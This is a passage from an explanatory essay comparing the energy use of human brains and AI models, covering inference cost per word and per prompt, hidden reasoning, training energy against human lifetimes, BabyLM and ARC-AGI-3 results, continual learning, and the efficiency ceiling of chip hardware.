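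Larger models use more energy, however, and many measurements cover only the accelerators. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) estimates the energy a large model uses, including the whole server and the data centre's cooling. Its main estimate covers three models with between 253 and 671 billion weights. The estimated median energy is 0.31 watt-hours per query, with a median answer of 300 tokens, which works out at about 7 joules per word. The paper also collects earlier measurements, including the two Llama figures below.

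| Speaker or model | What the figure covers | Joules per word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | Accelerator only | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Accelerators only | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Accelerators only | 4 |
| Person speaking | Whole brain | 6 |
| Models above 200 billion weights | Server and cooling | 7 |

A model with tens of billions of weights uses clearly less energy than a person speaking. According to Chung and colleagues, accelerators account for 50% to 70% of a data centre's energy, so including the rest would raise the first two machine figures to at most 1.6 joules. The largest models on H100 chips use about as much energy as a person. Oviedo and colleagues add idle machines, spare capacity and networking separately, which would raise their figure from 7 joules to nearly 10.

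A model's energy use depends on its design and the chip it runs on, as well as its number of weights. Many recent models use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the weights. Chung and colleagues found that Qwen 3 32B used 3.6 times as much energy per token as a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. At the same speed, the newer B200 chip usually used less energy than the H100, with a median saving of 35% for language models.

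The speaker's 6 joules also power everything else her brain does while she talks, such as keeping her upright, following the listener's face and controlling her breathing. Olin-Ammentorp includes this energy because a brain can't switch those functions off. A machine that processed images or video as well as text would use more energy too. When Chung and colleagues gave models images along with text, the energy per token was 1.1 to 5.2 times higher than for text alone. With video it was 1.3 to 15 times higher, partly because the host computer's ordinary processor couldn't prepare the video quickly enough to keep the accelerator busy. A fifteen-fold increase would eliminate most of Qwen 3 32B's energy advantage over a speaker.

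### Serving one person or many

The low figures for language models depend on batching. In Olin-Ammentorp's formula for energy per token, (mb + k)/b, a batch of b requests shares the fixed energy k, and each request adds m. Two of the measurements that Chung and colleagues made with Qwen 3 32B supply values for m and k:

m + k/128 = 0.209 joules

m + k/512 = 0.151 joules

Solving these equations gives about 9.9 joules for k and 0.13 joules for m. A request processed alone would use about 10 joules per token, or 20 joules per word, more than three times what a speaker uses. With four requests in the batch, the model would use 5.2 joules per word, slightly less than the speaker, and with 16 it would use 1.5.

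Estimating the energy of one request from batches of 128 and 512 means extrapolating far beyond the data, but a separate calculation gives a similar answer. The model's weights take up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A B200 can read about 8 terabytes per second, so reading them all takes 8 milliseconds and, at 1 kilowatt, uses 8 joules.

Memory also limits how large a batch can be. A language model stores intermediate results for every token in a conversation, so long conversations leave room for fewer requests. Qwen 3 32B could handle 512 short conversations at once but only 128 long reasoning problems. Adding chips can save energy by making room for larger batches. In one setup, a single chip running the model GPT-OSS 120B had room for 64 requests, while two chips had room for 2,048 and used less energy per token.

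The brain doesn't need batches, because a synapse both stores a connection's strength and applies it to each arriving spike, without moving it to a separate processor. Olin-Ammentorp considers this combination of low-energy, dense memory and computing a more important advantage than operations per joule.

Holding the brain's estimated 59 to 590 terabytes would take about 200 to 2,000 of the accelerators with the most memory in his survey. At roughly a kilowatt each, they would draw 200 kilowatts to 2 megawatts, so they would have to serve 10,000 to 100,000 people at once to bring each person's share down to 20 watts. Olin-Ammentorp's estimate of 4.7 bits per synapse counts only the information stored in a synapse's size, not in other properties that affect how it behaves, such as how likely it is to release neurotransmitter.

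The memory gap matters less for tasks that need less memory. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights takes up 1 terabyte, and such models can answer questions on more subjects than any one person could. But a robot that has to react to its surroundings can't wait for other robots' requests to fill a batch, and the brain uses much less energy than a machine that processes one request at a time.

### Energy per prompt

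Several companies have published figures for the energy used per prompt. Dividing each figure by the brain's power use, 20 watts, shows how long a brain could run on the same energy.

| Prompt | Watt-hours | Time a brain could run |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt, measured by Google | 0.24 | 43 seconds |
| Median query to a large model, estimated by Microsoft researchers | 0.31 | 56 seconds |
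| "Average" ChatGPT query, according to OpenAI's chief executive | 0.34 | 61 seconds |
| Median long reasoning query, estimated by Microsoft researchers | 3.9 | 12 minutes |

A machine uses less energy than a person's brain to respond to an ordinary prompt if the person would need more than about a minute, but more if she knows the answer and can say it in ten seconds.

Older estimates were much higher, such as a widely cited 2023 figure of 2.9 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query. Oviedo and colleagues attribute such figures largely to tests that used neither batching nor the software that companies use to run models efficiently. For Llama 3.1 70B, one such test gives about 1 watt-hour per query after an adjustment for number precision, while a test with realistic batches gives 0.04. Efficiency has also improved quickly. Elsworth and colleagues report that the median Gemini prompt's energy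 use fell 33-fold in a year, which implies that it had been about 8 watt-hours.

A median gives a poor estimate of the total, because a few long queries use much of the energy. Oviedo and colleagues calculate that a service answering a billion queries a day would use 0.7 gigawatt-hours, or 0.7 watt-hours per query, more than twice the median. If a tenth of the queries needed long reasoning, the average would rise to 1.7 watt-hours, enough to run a brain for five minutes.

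In *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, Garland and Heneghan (2026) modelled AI use at Australian universities and found the same problem. The most demanding 10% of requests used about 60% of the energy. Their model also includes AI agents, which may call a language model many times after a single user message to plan, search or read documents. Multiplying a typical figure per query by the number of user messages would underestimate present energy use by a factor of about 3.4. The factor rises to about 15 in a scenario for 2030 with heavy use of agents. These results depend on assumptions about how people use AI and how companies run their models, since providers publish little about either.

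### Hidden reasoning

Many models now write out a long chain of reasoning, which the user may never see, before they answer. Suppose a model writes 10,000 hidden tokens and then a 200-word answer of 400 tokens. If every token uses the same energy, the energy per delivered word rises by a factor of:

(10,000 + 400) / 400 = 26

The real increase can be larger, because long outputs take up memory, so fewer requests can be processed together. Qwen 3 32B used 0.312 joules per token on reasoning problems, about twice as much as in ordinary conversation. At that rate, the whole answer takes about 3,200 joules, or 16 joules per delivered word. That is 54 times the energy used without reasoning, and more than the 6 joules per word that a person uses when speaking.

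However, a person may also have to think before answering. Speaking 200 words takes one minute and 1,200 joules. If the speaker first thinks for two minutes, she uses 3,600 joules in total, slightly more than Qwen 3 32B. A larger model would use more energy than she does. The long queries that Oviedo and colleagues describe work out at about 2.8 joules per token. At that rate, the same answer would take 29,000 joules, enough to run a brain for 24 minutes.

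In tests by Chung and colleagues, the accelerators used an average of 184 joules for a conversational response and 4,625 joules for a reasoning problem, 25 times as much. A brain uses 184 joules in nine seconds and 4,625 joules in just under four minutes.

For longer tasks, we can make a rough estimate from the 139,000 tokens that Artificial Analysis expected Claude Fable 5 to write per task in its AA-Briefcase test. At 0.312 to 2.8 joules per token, that would take 43,000 to 390,000 joules, enough to run a brain for between 36 minutes and 5.4 hours. Claude Fable 5's energy use could lie outside this range, and the estimate leaves out the energy used to read documents and tool output. The machine probably uses less energy than the brain of a professional who needs a full day for the same task, but more than the brain of one who needs half an hour.

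Failed attempts add to the energy needed for each success. If a model succeeds half the time and its failures are easy to recognise, each success takes two attempts on average, which doubles the energy. If failures are hard to recognise, a person has to check every answer. Her brain uses 1,200 joules in a minute of checking, slightly more than the large model's median query.

### Writing a page and drawing a picture

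People look more efficient when speaking than when writing because speaking is much faster. In *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024) assume that an author writes 300 words per hour, so a 250-word page takes 50 minutes. They report that AI's carbon emissions per page are 130 to 1,500 times lower than a human writer's.

The estimate for a human writer includes a share of everything that causes emissions in an average resident's life, including home, travel and food. For a US resident, this comes to about 1.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per hour, or 1,400 grams per page. For a resident of India, it is 180 grams per page. The estimate for a ChatGPT query is 2.2 grams, most of it from an assumed share of training.

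The difference is much smaller if we count only the energy the brain uses. A large model uses 7 joules per word, or about 1,900 joules per page.

| What the count includes | Joules for one page |
|---|---|
| Large model without hidden reasoning | 1,900 |
| Writer's brain, extra over rest (about 1 W) | 3,000 |
| Writer's whole brain (20 W) | 60,000 |
| Writer's laptop (75 W) | 225,000 |

The machine uses about one-thirtieth as much energy as the writer's whole brain, but only a little less than the extra energy her brain uses to write. If the machine also does hidden reasoning, it could use more than that extra energy.

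The comparison changes in a similar way for illustration. Tomlinson and colleagues estimate from typical prices and hourly pay that a commercial illustration takes 3.2 hours. They also estimate that Midjourney, an image generator, causes up to 2,900 times lower emissions than a human illustrator. A brain uses about 230,000 joules in 3.2 hours. Their highest estimate for Midjourney is 40 seconds on a 400-watt chip, or 16,000 joules, which is about one-fourteenth as much.

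A writer who hands a page to a machine still heats her home and eats dinner, so it doesn't make sense to assign all of her emissions to her work. Using AI only changes how she spends the 50 minutes. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that how people use the freed time may also harm the environment. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, calls this the "spare time rebound effect".

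AI may also add to human work instead of replacing it. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video, points out that film-makers often add generated clips to conventionally shot footage, so the AI's energy use is added to that of filming. The most demanding video model that Chung and colleagues tested used 1.16 million joules for a clip of 129 frames, as much as a brain uses in 16 hours.

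The laptop comparison is more useful because it doesn't depend on how the writer lives. Tomlinson and colleagues estimate that 50 minutes on a laptop causes 27 grams of emissions, about 12 times as much as a ChatGPT query. But someone who uses AI needs a computer too. If she spends one minute writing the prompt and two minutes reading the result, her brain uses 3,600 joules and her laptop uses 13,500, while a large model uses about 1,900 to write the page.

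## Do brains learn with less energy and less data than machines?

Energy per word or per prompt leaves out the energy used for learning. A person grows up for about two decades before she can do most professional work, and a large language model trains for weeks or months on thousands of chips.

Over 25 years, or 219,000 hours, a person's energy use comes to:

100 watts × 219,000 hours ≈ 22 megawatt-hours (MWh) for the whole body

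20 watts × 219,000 hours ≈ 4.4 MWh for the brain

Both totals are slightly high, because a small child uses less energy than an adult. Olin-Ammentorp counts the whole body and finds that 25 years of life, about one generation, takes as much energy as training a model with 10 billion weights. This estimate fits models from early 2023. Meta reported using 36 MWh to train its first Llama model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens.

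The energy used in training grows with both the number of weights and the amount of text, because training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Llama 3.1 8B, released in 2024, has only slightly more weights than the first model, but it was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 28 times as much energy.

| Model | Training energy (MWh) | Equivalent 25-year lives, whole body | Equivalent 25-year lives, brain only |
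|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B (2023) | 36 | 1.6 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 1,020 | 46 | 230 |
| Llama 4 Scout (2025) | 3,500 | 160 | 800 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 21,600 | 980 | 4,900 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 310,000 | 14,000 | 70,000 |

The figures for Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 are the chip-hours that Meta published multiplied by 700 watts, the chip's maximum power. They exclude cooling and the rest of the server. Epoch AI estimated the figure for xAI's Grok 4. Companies rarely disclose the training energy of their largest models, so figures for 2026 are mostly guesswork. For scale, a data centre that drew 500 megawatts for 90 days would use about 1.1 million MWh, as much as 49,000 people use in 25 years.

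One brain therefore learns with far less energy than one large model, but the two learn different things. The model can answer questions on more subjects than any person has studied, while the person can also cook, drive and comfort a friend.

### Sam Altman's comparison

At an event hosted by The Indian Express in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered a question about the energy used to train AI by saying that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human". He mentioned some twenty years of life and all the food a person eats in that time (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*). *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, also quotes the remark and reports criticism from industry leaders and sustainability advocates.

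A person using 100 watts consumes 17.5 MWh in twenty years. Altman is right that this is a lot of energy, but training Llama 3.1 405B took over a thousand times as much, so this comparison alone favours the person. His argument depends on two further claims, which appear in a summary of the interview by the website Stellar Moments. One is that a person also benefits from the evolution of the 100 billion humans who have ever lived. The other is that the fair comparison is energy per question after training, where AI may already be more efficient.

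People also object that nobody raises a child in order to get questions answered. A child's food sustains a life that has value whether or not she ever does paid work, whereas a company trains a model only for what the model will do. This is a good reason not to treat raising a child as an expense that AI could save, but it doesn't affect how much energy each kind of system uses to learn.

### Does evolution count as training?

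If 100 billion people lived for an average of 30 years on 100 watts, they used about 2.6 trillion MWh, over eight million times the estimate for Grok 4. If we assigned all of it to one person, the brain would be by far the less efficient learner. But everyone alive today inherited the results. Divided among 8 billion people, it comes to about 330 MWh each, less than a third of the training energy of Llama 3.1 8B. (The average lifespan is a guess, and the total leaves out every ancestor before the first humans.)

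Evolution also did something closer to designing a network and its learning method than to training its weights. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth 2 bits, or about 750 megabytes. The brain's synapses can store an estimated 59 to 590 terabytes, at least about 79,000 times as much, so the genome can't specify the strength of each one. It can only give rules for growing the brain and for how synapses change with experience.

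Those rules can still contain a great deal. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that animals owe much of their behaviour to their genes rather than to clever learning. A foal, for example, can stand and walk within hours of birth. Human babies are much more helpless, but they too start with a brain that evolved for the world they will meet, whereas a language model starts training with random weights.

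But language models also benefit from evolution, because people with evolved brains designed them and wrote their training text. Anyone who counts evolution in the brain's total should therefore count it in the machine's too. The simplest fair comparison leaves it out of both.

### Dividing the energy among copies

The owner of a trained model can copy its weights onto any number of chips. If copies of Llama 3.1 405B did the work of more than 980 people, the training energy per person replaced would be less than the energy used to raise one person. For Grok 4, the threshold is 14,000 people.

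Training energy can be divided among single questions in the same way. Suppose a person works 1,800 hours a year for 40 years. The 22 MWh she used in her first 25 years comes to about 306 watt-hours per hour of work, or 5.1 per minute. A model that took 310,000 MWh to train and then answered a billion queries a day for a year would use 0.85 watt-hours of training energy per query. If each query would have taken the person a minute, the model's training energy per query would fall below hers after about two months.

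At a billion queries a day, training adds 0.85 watt-hours to each query. That is more than the average of 0.7 watt-hours that Oviedo and colleagues calculate for answering a query on such a service, so training more than doubles the total energy per query. Few models are used this heavily, and a company may replace a model within a year, while a person keeps what she learned for decades.

Whether to divide a model's training energy among its answers depends on the purpose of the comparison. Dividing it makes sense when choosing the system that will answer a billion questions with the least energy, but not when asking which system is better at learning, because copying a model doesn't make its training more efficient. A robot that must learn the layout of one particular house can't spread the training energy across many copies.

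### Failed experiments and other people's writing

Published figures for training a model usually cover only the final run. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours, and noted that this left out earlier research and experiments. Epoch AI estimated that most of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and unreleased models, not to the final runs of models it released. If that is typical, developing a model takes at least twice as much energy as the published figure.

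A person's 22 MWh includes the energy she used in her own failed attempts, such as the words she mispronounced as a toddler, but leaves out the energy her parents and teachers used. A teacher who spends 13,000 hours with a class of 25 uses about 0.05 MWh per pupil, a negligible amount. A parent who spends five years looking after one child adds 4.4 MWh.

Gathering data makes a bigger difference for the machine. Fifteen trillion tokens are about 7.5 trillion words. At the speed of 300 words per hour that Tomlinson and colleagues assume, writing them would take 25 billion hours. The writers' bodies would use about 2.5 million MWh in that time, over a hundred times the energy used to train Llama 3.1 405B. It seems unreasonable to count this energy toward the model, since people wrote the text for other reasons and others can still read it. The energy for failed experiments belongs in the total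 because developers ran them only to build models, though they may use what they learned in several models.

### A hundred million words

Children need far fewer words to learn language than language models do. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023), a child can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words. Someone who heard 20,000 words a day would reach that number in just under 14 years. Current models typically learn from trillions of words (*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, 2026). Hearing the 7.5 trillion words used to train Llama 3.1 at the same rate would take about a million years.

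Part of this difference exists because developers want models to know more, and extra text keeps improving a model's knowledge. Learning grammar doesn't require the trillions of words they use. The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests what a model can learn from about as much language as a child encounters. Its main track, Strict, limits entrants to 100 million words, and a smaller track limits them to 10 million.

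*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes 32 models from 15 participants. For the first time, the organisers limited models to about ten passes through their training text, because children don't hear the same sentences hundreds of times. The models did best on grammar. One test uses pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they are grammatical, and checks which sentence a model assigns a higher probability. Some models trained on 100 million words came close to a Llama model with 70 billion weights.

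They did worse on tests that require understanding. All of them scored below people on GLUE, a collection of tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On tests of basic knowledge of the world, they scored within a few points of 50%, the score expected from guessing. Another paper from the same workshop tested whether models can detect when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, for example by saying something irrelevant. Models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

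The small models also don't learn to pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, a skill that large models rely on. Charpentier and colleagues cite research showing that the circuits for this appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is 12 to 25 times the Strict track's limit, assuming two tokens per word. No entry in the Strict track beat the baselines, which included the previous year's winning method, and using more computing power didn't reliably help in either text-only track. The most effective entries changed the network's design or its training objective.

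BabyLM's results suggest that a learner without a human brain can learn most of English grammar from about as many words as a child encounters. They don't yet show that it can learn what the sentences mean from that many words. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese in the 2026 round, which will help show whether the methods work only for English.

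### What a child receives besides words

A child who hears "cup" can usually see one, reach for it and find out what happens when it tips over. In 2024 the computer scientist Yann LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that her eyes have sent her brain about 20 megabytes per second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 megabytes ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

He estimated that a large language model is trained on 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, about one-fiftieth as many bytes as the child learns from.

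This estimate overstates the child's advantage, because what she sees changes little from moment to moment, while text carries a lot of meaning per byte. Children born blind also learn to speak fluently, so learning to speak doesn't depend on those 10¹⁵ bytes of vision, although these children still have touch, sound and people who respond to them.

BabyLM has tried to supply some of what text leaves out. In 2025 one track combined text with images, but it attracted a single entry, which did worse than the organisers' baselines. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that the image data they provided may have limited performance. In another track, a model could learn from a teacher model. The winner wrote endings to stories, which a Llama model marked for coherence, readability and creativity. Models in this track generally did no better than those trained only on text. The Llama model had also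 been trained on trillions of tokens, so the winner benefited indirectly from far more than 100 million words.

A child also chooses much of her own data. She can ask a question, repeat a word to see whether anyone understands it, or drop the same spoon ten times. A language model in training normally receives its text in an order that doesn't depend on what it has not yet learned.

### Games without instructions

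*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test from the ARC Prize Foundation that measures how much experience a system needs in a situation it has never met. The test consists of 135 simple computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. The games use no words or numbers and rely only on ideas that young children have, for example that objects persist and can block each other. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine the rules that the player worked out in earlier ones.

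The score depends on how many actions a player takes. If a person needs h actions to complete a level and the machine needs a, the machine's score for that level is

(h/a)²

with a small bonus for beating the human number. The person here is a fairly good player, such as the third best of the four or five who completed the level. A machine that takes twice as many actions gets 25% of the credit, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that this makes aimless exploration very expensive. Later levels count for more, so a lucky start earns little.

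People can solve all the games, in the sense that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. Many testers failed, so an average person would score below 100%.

When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. This harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model keep only the notes it writes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that Astra scored 99.9% on a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long histories. On that harness, at a different reasoning setting, Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

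An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the official harness, which, according to The Decoder, discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the score rose when the model could keep its reasoning. So some of the early difference between people and machines came from the harness discarding that reasoning.

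Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models released since Astra, beats it on several benchmarks, but doesn't give Fable's ARC-AGI-3 score.

ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI, and Astra's results are strong evidence against that. But the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals, and the foundation doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers could train a model on large numbers of similar games, which would make the private games less new to it than to a person.

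The score also doesn't count thinking, so a model can write thousands of tokens before each action without losing points. ARC Prize estimates that a person's brain uses 30 watt-hours in a 90-minute session of nine games, or 3.3 watt-hours per game. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or $342 per game. If 1% of that went to electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, each game took 17 kilowatt-hours, about 5,000 times as much as the brain used. The 1% is an assumption, but the machine would use less energy than the person only if the true share were thousands of times smaller. Astra can therefore learn a new game from less experience than most people need, but it uses far more energy.

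### Learning without a separate training phase

A brain learns while it is in use, with no separate training phase. The synapses that let a waiter recognise a customer also change as he learns her name, so he can greet her by it the next day. This is called continual learning when the new learning doesn't destroy what the system already knows.

Most language models learn in two separate ways. During training, an algorithm adjusts their weights. After that the weights stay fixed, and anything new has to go into the context, the text the model is currently working from. For example, Astra's notes on a game are in its context, and if nobody saves them, the model has to work out the rules again the next time it plays.

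Simply continuing the training doesn't solve the problem. Suppose engineers teach a network French and then train it only on Spanish. The algorithm changes every weight in whatever direction reduces errors in Spanish. Many of those weights also helped with French, but the new training data contains no French sentences that would reveal the damage, so the network's French gets steadily worse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

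Mixing old examples with new ones prevents much of the forgetting, but it takes extra computation and requires keeping the old data. Engineers can also penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, or freeze the original network and train a small add-on. The brain seems to use related methods, such as replaying recent experiences during sleep. Olin-Ammentorp emphasises that the brain also changes mainly the regions involved in an experience. He knows of no equally selective and effective method for choosing which weights to update in a large language model.

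Even so, the gap appears to come from current methods rather than a fundamental limit. No law of physics requires a machine to stop learning before it starts work, and the disputed proof that human-like cognition is too hard to learn doesn't depend on whether learning happens in one phase or two. Machines can already change their weights during use. In a 2024 competition on the first ARC-AGI test, which uses still puzzles instead of games, programs that trained on each new puzzle during the test reached 53.5%. However, they only had to learn enough to solve each puzzle, not build up knowledge over years.

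Continual learning would also make machines harder to run efficiently, because batching depends on users sharing the same weights. If each user's copy learned from that user's conversations, the copies would have different weights, and the chip would have to read each set separately. Each token from Qwen 3 32B could then take the 10 joules estimated for a lone request, instead of 0.15 joules in a large batch. Training only a small set of added weights for each user would avoid some of this increase, since users could still share the main weights, but it would limit how much each copy could learn.

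## How much more efficient could machine hardware become?

A chip uses far more energy to fetch a weight from memory than to multiply by it, so engineers can save energy by moving data less as well as by making the arithmetic more efficient.

### Where a chip's energy goes

*The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026) lists the energy of common operations in femtojoules (fJ), where 1 fJ is 10⁻¹⁵ joules:

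| Operation | Energy (fJ) |
|---|---|
| Add two 8-bit whole numbers | 7 |
| Multiply two 8-bit whole numbers | 70 |
| Read 64 bits from a small memory on the chip | 7,500 |
| Read 64 bits from HBM2, memory stacked beside the processor | 350,000 |
| Read 64 bits from ordinary computer memory (DDR3 or DDR4) | 1,300,000 |

At these rates, fetching one 8-bit weight from HBM2 takes about 44,000 fJ, while one multiply-accumulate takes 77 fJ. A chip has to use each weight about 570 times per fetch before the arithmetic uses as much energy as the fetching.

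Moving data takes energy because a chip sends a bit by charging or discharging a wire. The energy is proportional to the square of the voltage and to the wire's capacitance, the charge it stores per volt. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, found that the capacitance of a centimetre of on-chip wire stayed at about 2 picofarads throughout the industry's forecasts from 2007 to 2022. Smaller transistors need less energy to switch, but a centimetre of wire needs as much as before. According to *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026), the energy for 32-bit arithmetic fell about threefold between the 45 nm and 7 nm generations of chips, while the energy for reading ordinary memory didn't fall.

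*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) calculates the energy needed to read a language model's 7 billion 16-bit weights (14 gigabytes) from memory. Low-power memory uses about 20 trillionths of a joule per bit, so reading all the weights once for each token takes 2.24 joules. The paper calls this a floor that better arithmetic cannot lower. That is true for one user with that kind of memory, but reading the weights from high-bandwidth memory (HBM2) would take only 0.6 joules, and a hundred users in a batch could share each read.

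### The trend up to 2026

Leading AI chips have become roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The page also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean only 29% a year. It compares two Nvidia chips as well, and the B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per joule as the A100 of 2020, which works out at 32% a year.

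Much of the recent improvement has come from using less precise numbers. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, can perform up to 1.4 trillion 16-bit FLOP per joule, and Meta's MTIA chip up to 2.1 trillion, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Nvidia rates its 2026 chip, Rubin (the R200), at 4 quadrillion 16-bit FLOP/s. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) report in *Vera Rubin* that the chip draws 1,800 to 2,300 watts, depending on the power setting. That is 1.7 to 2.2 trillion FLOP per joule, only 1.2 to 1.6 times the H100's figure, whereas four years of growth at 40% a year would have multiplied it by 3.8.

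Rubin is much more efficient with 4-bit numbers, at 15 to 19 trillion FLOP per joule. Chu and colleagues explain that Nvidia doubled the width of Rubin's arithmetic units for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers but not for 16-bit ones. Epoch AI sees little or no room to go below 4 bits, so chip designers will need another source of improvement to continue the trend.

These figures are rated peaks, and they leave out the energy used by the rest of the data centre. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the GPUs' share of power in AI data centres at about 40%, below the 50% to 70% that Chung and colleagues give for accelerators. At 40%, halving the GPUs' energy use would save only 20% of the total, unless cooling and other equipment also used less.

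Progress can also come from moving data faster and with less waste. Nvidia's Rubin does barely more 16-bit arithmetic per joule than its predecessor, but its memory is much faster, and Nvidia projects up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt on one large model. The projection covers a complete rack, but it is Nvidia's own estimate, not an independent measurement.

### A ceiling for conventional transistors

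Ho and colleagues estimated the most FLOP per joule that conventional chips could ever achieve. They assumed 4-bit numbers and added up two uses of energy for each operation:

energy per FLOP = (Q × N) + (C × L × N × V²)

The first term is the energy used to switch transistors, where Q is the energy per switch and N is the number of transistors that switch. The second is the energy used to charge the wires between them, where C is the capacitance per metre of wire, L is the average length of a wire, and V is the voltage. Each switching transistor is assumed to have one wire, so N appears in both terms.

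They gave each quantity a range. A simple 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at a time, so N could be as low as 30. Control circuits could raise it to 3,000. For Q they started with the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing a bit releases, and allowed about 10 to 350 times as much, mainly for reliability. Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives:

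switching: (1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules) × 300 ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules

wires: (6.3 × 10⁻¹¹) × (4.9 × 10⁻⁸) × 300 × 0.06 ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules

The total is about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per FLOP, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew many random values from the ranges and got a central estimate about half as high, 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, with an uncertainty of roughly a factor of five in either direction.

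To compare this with the H100, they assumed that the energy for a multiplication rises with the square of the number of bits. A 16-bit multiplication then takes 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one, so the ceiling for 16-bit numbers is 290 trillion FLOP per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. The table applies the same rule to Rubin and gives all efficiencies in trillions of FLOP per joule. Those for the chips are rated peaks.

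| Number format | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) | Estimated ceiling | Room left above Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.4 | 1.7 to 2.2 | 290 | 130 to 170 times |
| 8-bit | 2.8 | 7.6 to 9.7 | 1,200 | 120 to 155 times |
| 4-bit | Not supported | 15 to 19 | 4,700 | 240 to 310 times |

Since 2022, chip makers have therefore used little of the room for improvement in 16-bit efficiency, and about a factor of three in 8-bit efficiency. If efficiency kept improving by 29% to 40% a year, 16-bit arithmetic would reach the ceiling in 15 to 20 years.

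The ceiling on chip efficiency is well above most estimates of the brain's efficiency. If we count only spikes arriving at synapses as the brain's operations, a chip at the ceiling would perform 67 to 670 times as many operations per joule as the brain. By Sharma's wider count, which includes more than these spikes, the chip would perform between about the same number and 94 times as many.

However, Ho and colleagues consider mainly the wires inside an arithmetic unit, not the much longer path to memory. At their ceiling, a 4-bit multiply-accumulate would use 0.4 fJ, but fetching the weight from HBM2 would still use about 22,000 fJ. A chip would have to use each weight about 50,000 times per fetch before arithmetic used as much energy as memory access. A perfect arithmetic unit would therefore save little energy in a machine that served one person.

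Buyers may not pay for much more efficiency either. Ho and colleagues calculate that five years of electricity for an H100 cost about $3,000, while the chip itself sold for $30,000. At those prices, a chip that used half as much electricity would save $1,500, so it wouldn't be worth paying even 10% more for it. The incentive is stronger where electricity is scarce. According to Chu and colleagues, several companies already run their GPUs below full power to get more work from each watt.

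### What counts as a measured improvement

The ceiling applies to digital chips that store information as electric charge, keep memory separate from arithmetic, work near room temperature and lose the energy used in each switching operation as heat. Engineers are trying to change each of these features.

Results for these alternatives are hard to compare because a figure may cover one device, one chip or a complete system. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) warns that performance per watt changes with the batch size, the precision, the number of zeros in the network and the equipment included. The most useful measurement is the total energy a complete system uses to do a useful task at a stated accuracy, but few of the alternatives have one.

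### Chips that send spikes

In a spiking chip, each core keeps its synaptic weights in its own memory, and an artificial neuron sends a message only when its internal value crosses a threshold. The circuits therefore do little work when nothing changes, so the chip is better suited to processing input from a camera watching a still room than to running a network in which most neurons are always active.

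Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. It has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and draws at most 2,600 watts. Intel reported more than 15 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, but the test network processed random noise, so it performed no useful task and had no accuracy to report. Only about a tenth of the network's connections were present and a tenth of its neurons active. Intel also reported a maximum of 380 trillion synaptic operations per second. At full power that is about 0.15 trillion per joule, 24 to 240 times fewer than the brain. The first figure is about 100 times higher than this, so it seems to include operations that the chips skipped.

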